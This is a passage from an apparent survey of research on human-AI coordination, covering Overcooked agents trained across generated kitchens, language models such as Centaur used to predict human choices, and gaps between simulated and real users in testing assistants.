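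An agreement reached this way cannot go out of date when the task changes, because the pair makes a new one each time. But Benintendi and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the same game, and a program picked out the relevant objects during training. All the partners were other agents, which read each other's attention maps directly. A robot working with a person would have to estimate where the person is looking and make its own focus visible to them.

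In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) object to other-play because people bring conventions from their own past and don't always choose the option that stands out. They train an agent with some partners that know only one convention and others that can follow several, but not all. The agent learns to try a better convention first and to give way if the partner doesn't follow. When some conventions earned higher rewards than others, the agent scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than earlier methods if its partner was adaptable, and up to 5 per cent lower if its partner was inflexible.

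This could help when a new task makes a convention inefficient. If the pot has moved and walking clockwise now takes longer, the agent could set off anticlockwise and see whether Ana follows. Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent only with simulated partners, and only on the task it had trained on. A person may lose patience with an agent that keeps trying to change the routine.

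## Training an agent across many environments

Most of the agents described so far trained in one kitchen or one small game, with only the partner varying. An agent can also train with a single partner in kitchens that change every game. Memorising a route doesn't help there, so the agent has to learn something that works wherever the pots are. Jha and colleagues found that this training also helps an agent work with partners it has never met, even though it practises only with a copy of itself.

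### One partner, many places

They call the method Cross-Environment Cooperation. A population-based method such as Fictitious Co-Play looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_p[ S(π, p; m) ]

where S is the score of the pair, m is one fixed kitchen, and the average is over partners p from a simulated population. Cross-Environment Cooperation maximises

J(π) = E_m[ S(π, π; m) ]

Here the average is over kitchens m, and the partner is always π itself, so nobody has to train a population first.

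Jha and colleagues first tried this in a game where two players start on opposite sides of a small open grid and each has to reach a different green square. The players lose a point for every step and earn 3 points for each step they spend on the two squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players, so the pair needs a convention. Self-play agents settle on one, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and fail with a stranger who settled on the opposite. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play can learn to go up when its partner goes down, but it fails when the squares move.

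The Cross-Environment Cooperation agents trained with random positions for the players and the squares, and never trained on the fixed version. When agents from separate training runs played the fixed version together, they scored 0.931. A perfect pair would score 0.955, because the players spend the first three of 100 steps walking. The agents also outscored both other methods, which had trained on those fixed positions (p < .001). In 100 other arrangements that were new to them, they scored 0.966.

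The agents need a memory to do this. Without one, they could not reach a positive score in 300 million steps of training.

### Generated kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that makes a new kitchen for each game:

1. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, chosen at random, and removes everything else.
2. It places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point where a player can reach them.
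3. It adds a second one of each on any free piece of wall.
4. It places the two players at random, one on each side if a barrier divides the kitchen.
5. It rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees.

The program can make about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It rejects any kitchen whose objects are in the same positions as in a test kitchen. The test kitchens are the five standard layouts and 100 generated ones.

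A "new kitchen" here is new only in the positions of its objects and players. The walls of all five standard layouts appear in training, so the tests do not measure how well the agent would do in kitchens with unfamiliar walls.

Every agent in the comparison trained for 3 billion steps. Agents using self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T each trained in one of five standard layouts, then played there with agents from other training runs of the same method. E3T is a form of self-play in which some of the partner's moves are random and the agent learns to predict what the partner will do. Cross-Environment Cooperation did not train in any of the five layouts, but it averaged 130.5 across them and outscored all three methods.

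In the 100 generated kitchens, the agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left and interacting, instead of the steps for making soup.

Agents from separate runs of one method could score well together just because they share a habit, such as walking clockwise, so the researchers also paired agents from different methods. In these pairings, Cross-Environment Cooperation did about as well as the population-based methods.

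They then made five copies of the agent and trained each for another 100 million steps in one of the standard layouts. This fine-tuning substantially raised the scores with strangers in those layouts. But in the 100 generated kitchens, the fine-tuned agents averaged only 41.7, less than the original agent. A household robot that practises in its owner's kitchen might similarly get better there and worse elsewhere.

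### Eighty people, two kitchens

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played games of 200 timesteps with the different agents in random order and answered seven questions after each game. Teams with the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent scored higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001) but lower than teams with E3T. The E3T agent had trained in the kitchen where it was tested, so only its partner was new.

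The players' ratings did not match the agents' scores. Players rated the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating. Its fine-tuned version also scored below E3T, but players rated it significantly higher (p < .01). *NiceWebRL* (2025), which describes the experiment's software, adds that players found the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent more human-like than E3T.

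Collisions probably explain part of the difference. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent bumped into people least often, and the researchers noticed it getting out of the way even when this delayed the soup. They also suggest that it followed people's lead even when their plan was poor, which would lower the score further. The better partner depends on the setting. Someone cooking at home may prefer an agent that stays out of the way, but a restaurant owner would probably choose the one that serves more soup.

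Some participants also played with single-layout agents in a kitchen where those agents had not trained. The agents failed there, and people found them the most frustrating of all.

### Varying the partner as well

An agent that practises only with itself can develop conventions. In the foraging game described earlier, the self-play agents that coped with new goals but did worse with new partners had trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation. When both the goals and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with a method that Zhang and colleagues call Cross-Environment Co-Play.

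This method has two stages. In the first, several agents train separately, each by self-play across the generated kitchens. Zhang and colleagues use six of them for the partner population and include copies from early, middle and late in their training, so the population varies in skill as well as in convention. In the second stage, they freeze these partners and train a new agent to maximise

J(π) = E_{m, p}[ S(π, p; m) ]

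The average now covers combinations of kitchen and partner. In each practice game, the agent may face a clumsy partner in an open kitchen or a skilled one in a narrow corridor.

Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety by training E3T on generated kitchens, with the partner's randomness set to 0.5. In training, this agent scored about half as much as the one without the random partner. In the five standard layouts, with partners it had not trained with, it averaged 28.2, compared with 130.5 for the other agent. They attributed the lower scores to the extra noise and thought a larger network and longer training might be needed.

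Zhang and colleagues make the task easier to learn by giving the agent something else to predict. The agent's network summarises the game so far in a latent representation z. From z and the agent's own action a, another part of the network predicts the next state s′. Training then maximises

J(π) − λ · E[ −ln p(s′ | z, a) ]

The second term is the prediction loss, weighted by λ. Suppose Ana is standing at a pot, holding an onion. To predict the next state, the agent has to predict both that she will drop the onion in and that the pot will then contain one more. The loss therefore encourages z to include information about both the partner and the kitchen.

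When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction loss, scores with strangers fell clearly. However, their agent also had frozen partners with conventions, which behave consistently enough for it to recognise them, while the partners in the earlier attempt moved at random and had no pattern to recognise. The two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from the prediction and how much from the better partners.

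The population was not unusually varied within any one kitchen. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently its members act in the same situation, on a scale where zero means they all act alike. Averaged over the standard layouts, their population scored 0.299, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for CoMeDi, which deliberately trains incompatible partners. Variety within a kitchen therefore does not explain the advantage, which most likely comes from training the agent with these partners in many different kitchens.

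When paired with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent beat all the other agents in the standard layouts and beat Cross-Environment Cooperation in 100 generated kitchens. It also did best with human proxies. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than all the others. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

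E3T was not among the six, so the study does not show whether the new agent beats the one method that had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation with people.

### What the agent remembers about its partner

Zhang and colleagues tested whether z contained information about the partner by using a simple classifier, similar to the linear probes described earlier, to predict whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late point in training. Its accuracy was above chance and rose as the game went on. The same test found no such pattern in an agent trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation, presumably because that agent had never needed to tell a good partner from a bad one.

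The researchers also applied the classifier to games with people. Participants it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but the relationship was loose. Self-reported experience is a rough check on the classifier, because a person who has never played the game may still be quick at it.

The agent seems to adapt its choices to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot already contains two onions, and the nearer pot on the right contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot and leave its partner to bring the third onion to the upper one, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to complete the upper pot's soup itself. In all five standard layouts, the agent's choices in the same situation depended on its partner's training stage more than chance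 would explain (p < .001).

The agent has less information about what its partner will do next. Its predictions of people's movements were better than chance, and more accurate for people who scored well. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that z captures a partner's broad skill level more than the specific intentions behind their actions. For example, z might indicate that Ana is a beginner without indicating that she is on her way to fetch a plate.

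They also suggest separating the information about the partner from the information about the kitchen, because z currently mixes the two. An agent would need that separation to reuse its knowledge of Ana elsewhere.

### General norms or familiar situations

Training across many kitchens surprisingly also prepares an agent for new people. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning general norms of cooperation, such as avoiding collisions, that work with many partners. They support this with maps of where agents walk in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent always went clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two played badly together. The agent trained across kitchens moved around more evenly, spent most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving point, and could work with both.

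Gessler and colleagues give a simpler explanation for most failures in Overcooked, which is that an unfamiliar partner takes the agent into situations it has never seen. They played with Carroll and colleagues' published agents in the Cramped Room layout and left plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down, although they could do every step needed to make the next soup.

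A small game shows how this can look like a coordination problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, and the pet determines which lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. He can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need a convention. Yet Bobs trained by self-play fail with a new Alice, because they have only seen the bulbs for their own partner's favourite button. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with everyone.

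Gessler and colleagues tested the same idea in Overcooked. They had ten agents play with each other in every combination and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued training with its own copy, starting each game from one of the saved situations. They repeated this process ten times. Two different agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention.

| Layout | Ordinary training, own copy | Ordinary training, stranger | Added situations, own copy | Added situations, stranger |
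|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the three layouts where strangers had trouble, the added situations shrank the gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger by 87 per cent in Forced Coordination, 58 per cent in Counter Circuit and 40 per cent in Coordination Ring. Coordination Ring is the layout where two cooks most obviously need to agree on a direction, so some of its remaining gap may come from conventions. The test was also fairly easy, because the saved situations came from games between the same ten training runs that later met as strangers, and the situations a new person will create can't be saved in advance.

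Generated kitchens would help in a similar way. An agent that has seen plates, pots and partners in many different places is more likely to cope when a person leaves a plate somewhere odd. This could also explain the low number of collisions, since an agent that knows many routes around a kitchen can easily give way. Neither study ran the other's training method, so it is unclear how much the agent also learned about cooperation.

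Other results show that training in varied environments does not remove conventions altogether. Jha and colleagues made a version of the two-destination game with a pair of green squares and a pair of pink ones. Players could use either pair, so they had four equally good ways to coordinate instead of two. With new partners on the fixed positions, Cross-Environment Cooperation scored 0.404, less than half of its 0.931 in the original game. It still did better than Fictitious Co-Play, at 0.251, and self-play, at 0.083. The drop in the foraging game with new partners also suggests that some conventions remain.

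One likely reason is that changing the environment breaks only conventions that depend on particular places. "Red goes up" stops working when the squares are side by side. "Take the nearer square" works in most arrangements, and strangers can arrive at it independently because it is efficient. But "use the green squares, not the pink ones" is arbitrary and still works in every arrangement. An agent that practises only with a copy of itself has no reason to drop that rule, so it also needs different partners.

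### A harder version of the game

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with many situations is not enough. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, the recipe changes, and in the new layouts only one cook can see which soup to make. In the first of three types of new layout, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, for a small penalty. The second type has no button, but both cooks can see whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In the third, the other cook's only clue to the recipe is what the informed cook puts in the pot.

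| Simpler layout of each type | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, stranger | Added situations, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button shows the recipe | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Only deliveries give feedback | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| The first cook's ingredients are the only clue | 172 | 36 | 112 |

Scores can be negative because a wrong soup loses points. Training on more situations helped most in the third type, where the informed cook's natural behaviour already shows the recipe. In the larger layout of each type, it raised the score with strangers by at most 20 points. Self-play agents had developed codes that strangers did not understand, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Fictitious Co-Play did not solve the problem either, and its agents never averaged more than 46 points with strangers.

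OvercookedV2 would be a good test of the claim that agents learn general norms by training in varied kitchens. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying their method on a harder game of this kind.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different approach. It trained sequence models, the kind of network behind chatbots, on recorded games. These models are meant to adapt to a partner by reading the history of their games together, without further training. In separate tests with new teammates and new layouts, the models often scored below simple random baselines and did not clearly improve as they played longer. Training on data from many partners may therefore not teach a network to adapt to a new one.

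### How much variety, and which kitchens

Agents can sometimes learn to handle new environments by training on about a thousand rather than billions. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels of four games, including a version of Overcooked. They then tested the agents on 100 other levels from the same generator. In all four games, agents trained on about 1,000 levels performed almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

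Training on more levels sometimes made agents worse at levels they already knew. In Overcooked, McKee and colleagues paired agents that had trained on different numbers of levels. On new levels, pairs scored higher when either player had trained on more levels. On a level that both players had trained on, pairs that had seen 100 or 1,000 levels did best, and those that had seen 10,000 did less well. Jha and colleagues found a similar trade-off when fine-tuning an agent, which got better in one kitchen and worse in others.

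The same study varied the partners separately, by training populations of one to eight agents on a single level. Larger populations produced better agents in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, and most of the improvement came from adding a second agent. Population size made no significant difference in a traffic game or a game about sharing apples. The value of varied partners evidently depends on the game. McKee and colleagues point out that levels can also differ in ways that don't matter to the players.

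If some kitchens teach more than others, the training program can choose them. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* starts with 6,000 generated kitchens and builds up a population of earlier copies of the agent. Each copy has its own list of the kitchens where the agent and that copy scored lowest together. The program picks the next partner by

next partner = the copy p with the smallest min over kitchens m on its list of S(π, p; m)

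It then usually picks one of the worst kitchens on that copy's list, or sometimes a random new one. As the agent improves, the lists fill up with harder kitchens.

Earlier curricula for competitive games chose kitchens by regret, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible one. In this study, choosing kitchens with low scores worked better with a human proxy in all five unseen kitchens. In tests between agents, the regret-based methods did worse than choosing kitchens at random.

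Chaudhary and colleagues had found the opposite when they searched for difficult partners. Choosing by low score led to hopeless partners, while choosing by regret led to useful ones. They could measure regret directly by letting each partner play with its own copy. In a new kitchen, nobody knows the best possible score, so a curriculum has to estimate it, and a poor estimate may explain the poor results. When choosing by low score, however, the program can pick combinations that are too difficult to learn from. With real people, the agent had no advantage in the hardest of the five kitchens. Its training partners were all earlier versions of itself, which limits how much their strategies can differ.

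Kang and colleagues trained their own agent for 30 million steps in a single layout, while Cross-Environment Cooperation took 3 billion. Training across kitchens is therefore worth the computing time only if the agent will work in more than about 100 of them, or in ones that nobody can specify in advance. It also requires a simulator that can change the kitchen, which Kang and colleagues' method does not.

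### The same soup in every kitchen

Jha et al. and Zhang et al. changed only the layout and kept the rules and reward the same, so every training partner learned to earn points from the same onion soup. An agent can do well in all these kitchens without learning that a person might want tomato soup or be unable to carry a pot. If Ana avoids tomatoes, we can't tell from these experiments whether the agent would find out why.

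Most of the kitchens also don't require much cooperation. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, point out that Jha and colleagues' generator accepts any kitchen the pair can solve, including those where one cook could do everything. In such a kitchen, a good partner mostly has to stay out of the other cook's way, which may be why the agent learned to do that so well.

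Molinghen and colleagues studied cooperation in a grid game with coloured lasers. A laser kills any player of another colour, but a player of the same colour can safely stand in the beam and block it while the others pass. The researchers used a logic solver to separate the layouts that require this help from those that the team can finish without it. They then trained agents with five learning methods on up to 500 layouts and tested them on new ones.

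Training on more layouts taught players to escape but not to help each other. Where help was unnecessary, increasing the number of training layouts from one to 500 raised the average share of players who reached an exit from 31 to 81 per cent, and the whole team succeeded in up to 79 per cent of games. Where help was necessary, the share of players who reached an exit never rose above 29 per cent, and the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4 per cent of games.

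The laser game is a hard test because blocking a beam earns no reward by itself, and players rarely discover by accident that it is useful. In further tests where each layout required a particular pattern of help, teams succeeded in only 332 of 15.75 million games. The agents had barely learned to help, so this result is little evidence of whether help would carry over to new layouts once they had learned it. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, agents can learn to depend on each other because every delivered soup rewards them both.

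Neither cross-environment method carries knowledge of a particular person from one kitchen to the next, because the agent models its partner from the current game only. If it works out during one game that Ana is a beginner, it has to do so again in the next. Remembering her skill level would probably help, because it is likely to be similar in another kitchen with the same rules. But participants in both studies stayed in one kitchen throughout, so the experiments could not measure what an agent would gain by remembering them in a new one.

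## Language models as models of people

The human models described so far learned about people from one activity, or relied on goals and abilities that researchers had listed for that activity. A clone of Ana in the kitchen cannot predict what she will order in a restaurant, because its inputs are the positions of pots and onions. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes text as input and has learned from a vast amount of writing about what people do and why. Given a description of the restaurant and the fact that Ana dislikes tomatoes, it can make a sensible prediction of her order without any recordings of people eating there.

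A language model's guess about a person rests on knowledge of people in general. Researchers use language models to predict a person's next choice, to simulate a user when training or testing another agent, and to work with a person directly. A model can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the others.

### Predicting choices in experiments

The best-known general predictor is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024) and later published the work in Nature as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They first compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. For each participant, it contains a plain-English transcript of the instructions, what happened and what the person chose. The experiments include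 slot machines with unknown payouts, memory tests and problems where each choice affects the next.

The training is behaviour cloning with text as the input. The loss includes only the words that record a choice, so the model learns to predict people's choices rather than to write instructions. Binz and colleagues left the original network unchanged and trained added parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of its size. This took about five days on one graphics processor.

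Centaur was tested on people who were not in its training data, and on experiments whose story, structure or topic was missing from that data. The table shows the average loss per choice, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before tuning | Model built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
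| New structure: three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur gave a typical human choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the models psychologists designed for each experiment. Losses cannot be compared across rows because the experiments offer different numbers of options.

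Some of the new tasks are closer than others to Centaur's training data. Psych-101 has slot-machine experiments with two options and with more than three, so the three-option version falls between cases Centaur had seen. Logical reasoning is a bigger step, and tuning raised the typical probability there only from 15 to 19 per cent. Centaur also did well on six other experiments that it had not trained on, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

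### Objections to Centaur

In all these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and had access to the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left key nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the task is. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the researchers left out the task entirely, and on other tasks it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the earlier choices.

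Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they kept only the letters that people had chosen, it still did so on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

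The test with the letter J is weaker than it looks. The transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor would soon learn to ignore the instruction. Deleting the instructions left a description of each round, from which a reader could guess much of the task. The version with only the letters is the most convincing test because it removes all information about the task. But Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use some of the information in the text.

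A more serious problem for an agent that needs a training partner is that Centaur may predict people well but behave unlike them when it makes the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds they swap. A program that usually repeats the previous choice predicts a sensible player well, because the player rarely switches. When the program plays by itself, its choices don't depend on the payouts, so it doesn't adjust to the swap as the player would.

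Centaur partly had this problem. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played the whole game itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. A simple learning program simulated the players whose choices Centaur predicted in this game, but Namazova and colleagues found similar problems with human data. In an experiment where people explore more when they have more rounds left, Centaur predicted their choices well but did not show this pattern in its own play. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did and made far more errors than people do.

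Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the experiment on exploration, finding that Centaur explored about as much as people, but the two teams used different measures. Binz and colleagues compared estimates of how strongly players were drawn to rewards and to new information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine as the rounds ran out. A simulated partner could match people on the first measure and still play poorly. The Minecraft clones described earlier were also better at predicting people than at playing.

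Other critics point to abilities that no person has. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for Science, reports complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds faster than any person could. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the model lacking even the basic limits of human thinking. An agent that relied on Centaur might therefore expect Ana to remember a longer shopping list than anyone could.

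The Centaur team had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the critique shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider programme.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, many of the same researchers (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) built a larger collection called Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. On tasks from outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This supports the claim that the tuning generalises, but it doesn't answer the objections about earlier choices or about play without human guidance. There is some evidence that Centaur's own play can be useful anyway. *Sparks of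 In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate participants in fifty experiments, and found that theories based on the simulated choices can also generalise to people.

### Assistants, personas and individuals

Language models first learn to continue text, and *post-training* then turns them into the assistants that most people use. The main finding of Psych-201 is that models predicted people better before post-training than after it in almost every comparison. The difference is small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it is growing. In the Qwen family of open models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. A likely reason is that post-training teaches models to give correct answers, which people often don't give.

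Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This is a popular way to make a model imitate a particular person, but it changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, so such details apparently do little to help predict what a person will choose.

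A person's behaviour in other tasks is more informative. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each do up to six tasks from a set of 12. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on Psych-101, then trained it to predict a person's choices in one task from a record of that person's behaviour in another. This tests how well a model predicts a familiar partner on a new task, which the cooking experiments almost never measured.

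Replacing the individual's record with someone else's, or leaving it out, tested whether the model used that record. The table shows the loss for people who were not in the training data.

| Kind of task to predict | Record of the same person | Record of another person | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Weighing risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
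| Sorting and estimating | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Cooperation and fairness | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The difference between the first two columns shows how much information about the individual improved the model's predictions. For risks and delays, the typical probability the model assigned to the person's choice rose from 42 to 45 per cent. For sorting and estimating, it rose by less than half a percentage point. A person's attitude to risk seems to carry over from one gamble to another, while the way they sort pictures is less related to what they did before.

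The benefit mostly disappeared when the task itself was missing from the training data. In that case, Cross-Centaur beat a version of Centaur without the cross-task training on nine of the 12 tasks, but by less than 0.01 on seven of those nine, and it did worse on the other three. The model had apparently learned how particular tasks relate to each other more than how to recognise a person in any task. Most participants also finished the study in well under an hour, so some of what carried over between tasks may have been their mood or effort that day.

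### Language models that play the user

To train or test an assistant, developers need a user for it to talk to. They usually give a second language model a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and tell it to act as the customer. This *simulated user* has the same role as the cloned cook in Overcooked, but developers can give it a new task by writing a paragraph.

*CollabLLM* (2025) uses simulated users to train an assistant. Ordinary post-training rewards an assistant for its next reply, which favours answering at once over asking what the user wants. CollabLLM instead simulates how the conversation could continue after a reply and rewards the reply for how well the whole conversation turns out, so a good question can receive a higher reward than a hasty answer. The researchers also tested the assistant with real people, who rated a writing session from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges.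 This test matters because the assistant learns which questions help the simulated user, and those may not help real people.

A model trained as an assistant is an odd choice for simulating a human user. It writes complete, well-organised messages, while people leave things out, make typing errors and change their minds. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users, so they trained models, called UserLMs, to act as users from the start.

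The training data was 384,336 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the person wanted, leaving out the details so that the new model couldn't simply copy the person's messages from it. The model then learned to predict those messages, and when the person would stop, from the summary and the conversation so far.

On conversations from a different collection, the larger UserLM had a *perplexity* of 7.4, which means that predicting each next piece of a person's message was about as hard as picking among seven equally likely options. The smaller UserLM scored 10.3, and the best model that Naous and colleagues had not trained themselves scored 20.8. Training also worked better when it started from a model without post-training than from an assistant, which fits the results from Psych-201.

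GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics problems was 57.4 per cent when the UserLM played the user and 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure to be more realistic. It may be, but a simulated user that explains its problem badly would also lower the score. Settling the question would require putting real people in the same conversations.

### The same agent with real people

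*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state. The study used the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same 165 tasks throughout, but replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most helpful ones.

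The conversations suggest why. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer tends to give its name, email address and order number in its first message, and rarely gets angry. The agent seldom has to work out what an impatient person means by "I need help with a return". An agent trained with such customers would have little reason to learn to ask clarifying questions.

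Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of realism into a score out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. Newer models were not much better. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and the much older GPT-4o scored 71.2. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

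The larger UserLM scored only 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it gave nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with it than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the UserLM's trouble following complicated instructions. The model had learned to imitate people in open-ended chats, with a vague summary of the goal, and much of what it learned did not carry over to the new task of customer service with a detailed script.

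The success rates also need some caution, because people's judgements often disagreed with the database check. People rated 71 per cent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants were also playing a role and had no real purchases to return, so someone who had lost real money would probably be even less patient.

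Errors in simulating people can also cancel out in an average. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded at them with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each of six success rates from 0 to 100 per cent, so the agent's average with the simulator was 50 per cent. This was close to the 45.2 per cent it achieved with people in the United States. But it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on those where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

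Part of the first difference is probably due to chance. Each task had only five simulated runs, and with a true success rate of 20 per cent, all five would fail about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the drop on the easier tasks.

The simulator was also a better substitute for some people than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates, measured at each level of difficulty, was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4 per cent with AAVE speakers. Among those aged 55 and over, it succeeded in 52.1 per cent with SAE speakers and 33.4 per cent with AAVE speakers. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not know that the agent served AAVE speakers much worse.

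### Knowing when the person is better placed

An assistant in a conversation also has to decide how much to do itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, studied this in a small maze where a language model and a person each control one figure. The pair wins when either figure reaches the target, but only one can move per turn. Each turn, the model moves its own figure, asks the person to move in a suggested direction, or lets the person choose. It receives the whole maze as text, while the person sees only the area around their own figure.

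In each game, one figure's route to the target was five steps long and the other's was five or seven. Li and colleagues first tested each model alone on 50 mazes, then had it play 120 games with people. The table shows how often the model gave the person the first move.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model is closer | Same distance | Person is closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
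| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone involved the person mainly when the person was closer. Command R, a much older model, asked for help about as readily when there was no reason to. Counting how often each model involved the person would not show this difference, because Command R involved the person more often overall. None of the models let the person choose the first direction freely, which is reasonable when only the model can see the whole maze.

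Li and colleagues stress that a comparison of four models can show an association between ability and better sharing of work, but not that one causes the other. The human partners were four of the paper's authors, and they played in only one kind of maze. The task itself may also create part of this association, because a model that cannot find its own shortest route also cannot tell whose route is shorter. One skill could therefore explain both results.

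The maze also requires very little knowledge of the person. The instructions call the partner a teammate without mentioning that it is human, and the person's only advantage is their position, which the model can see. If Ana's advantage were instead that she knew the neighbourhood or was good with difficult customers, the model would have to learn this from her behaviour or remember it from an earlier task.

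### What an assistant remembers about its user

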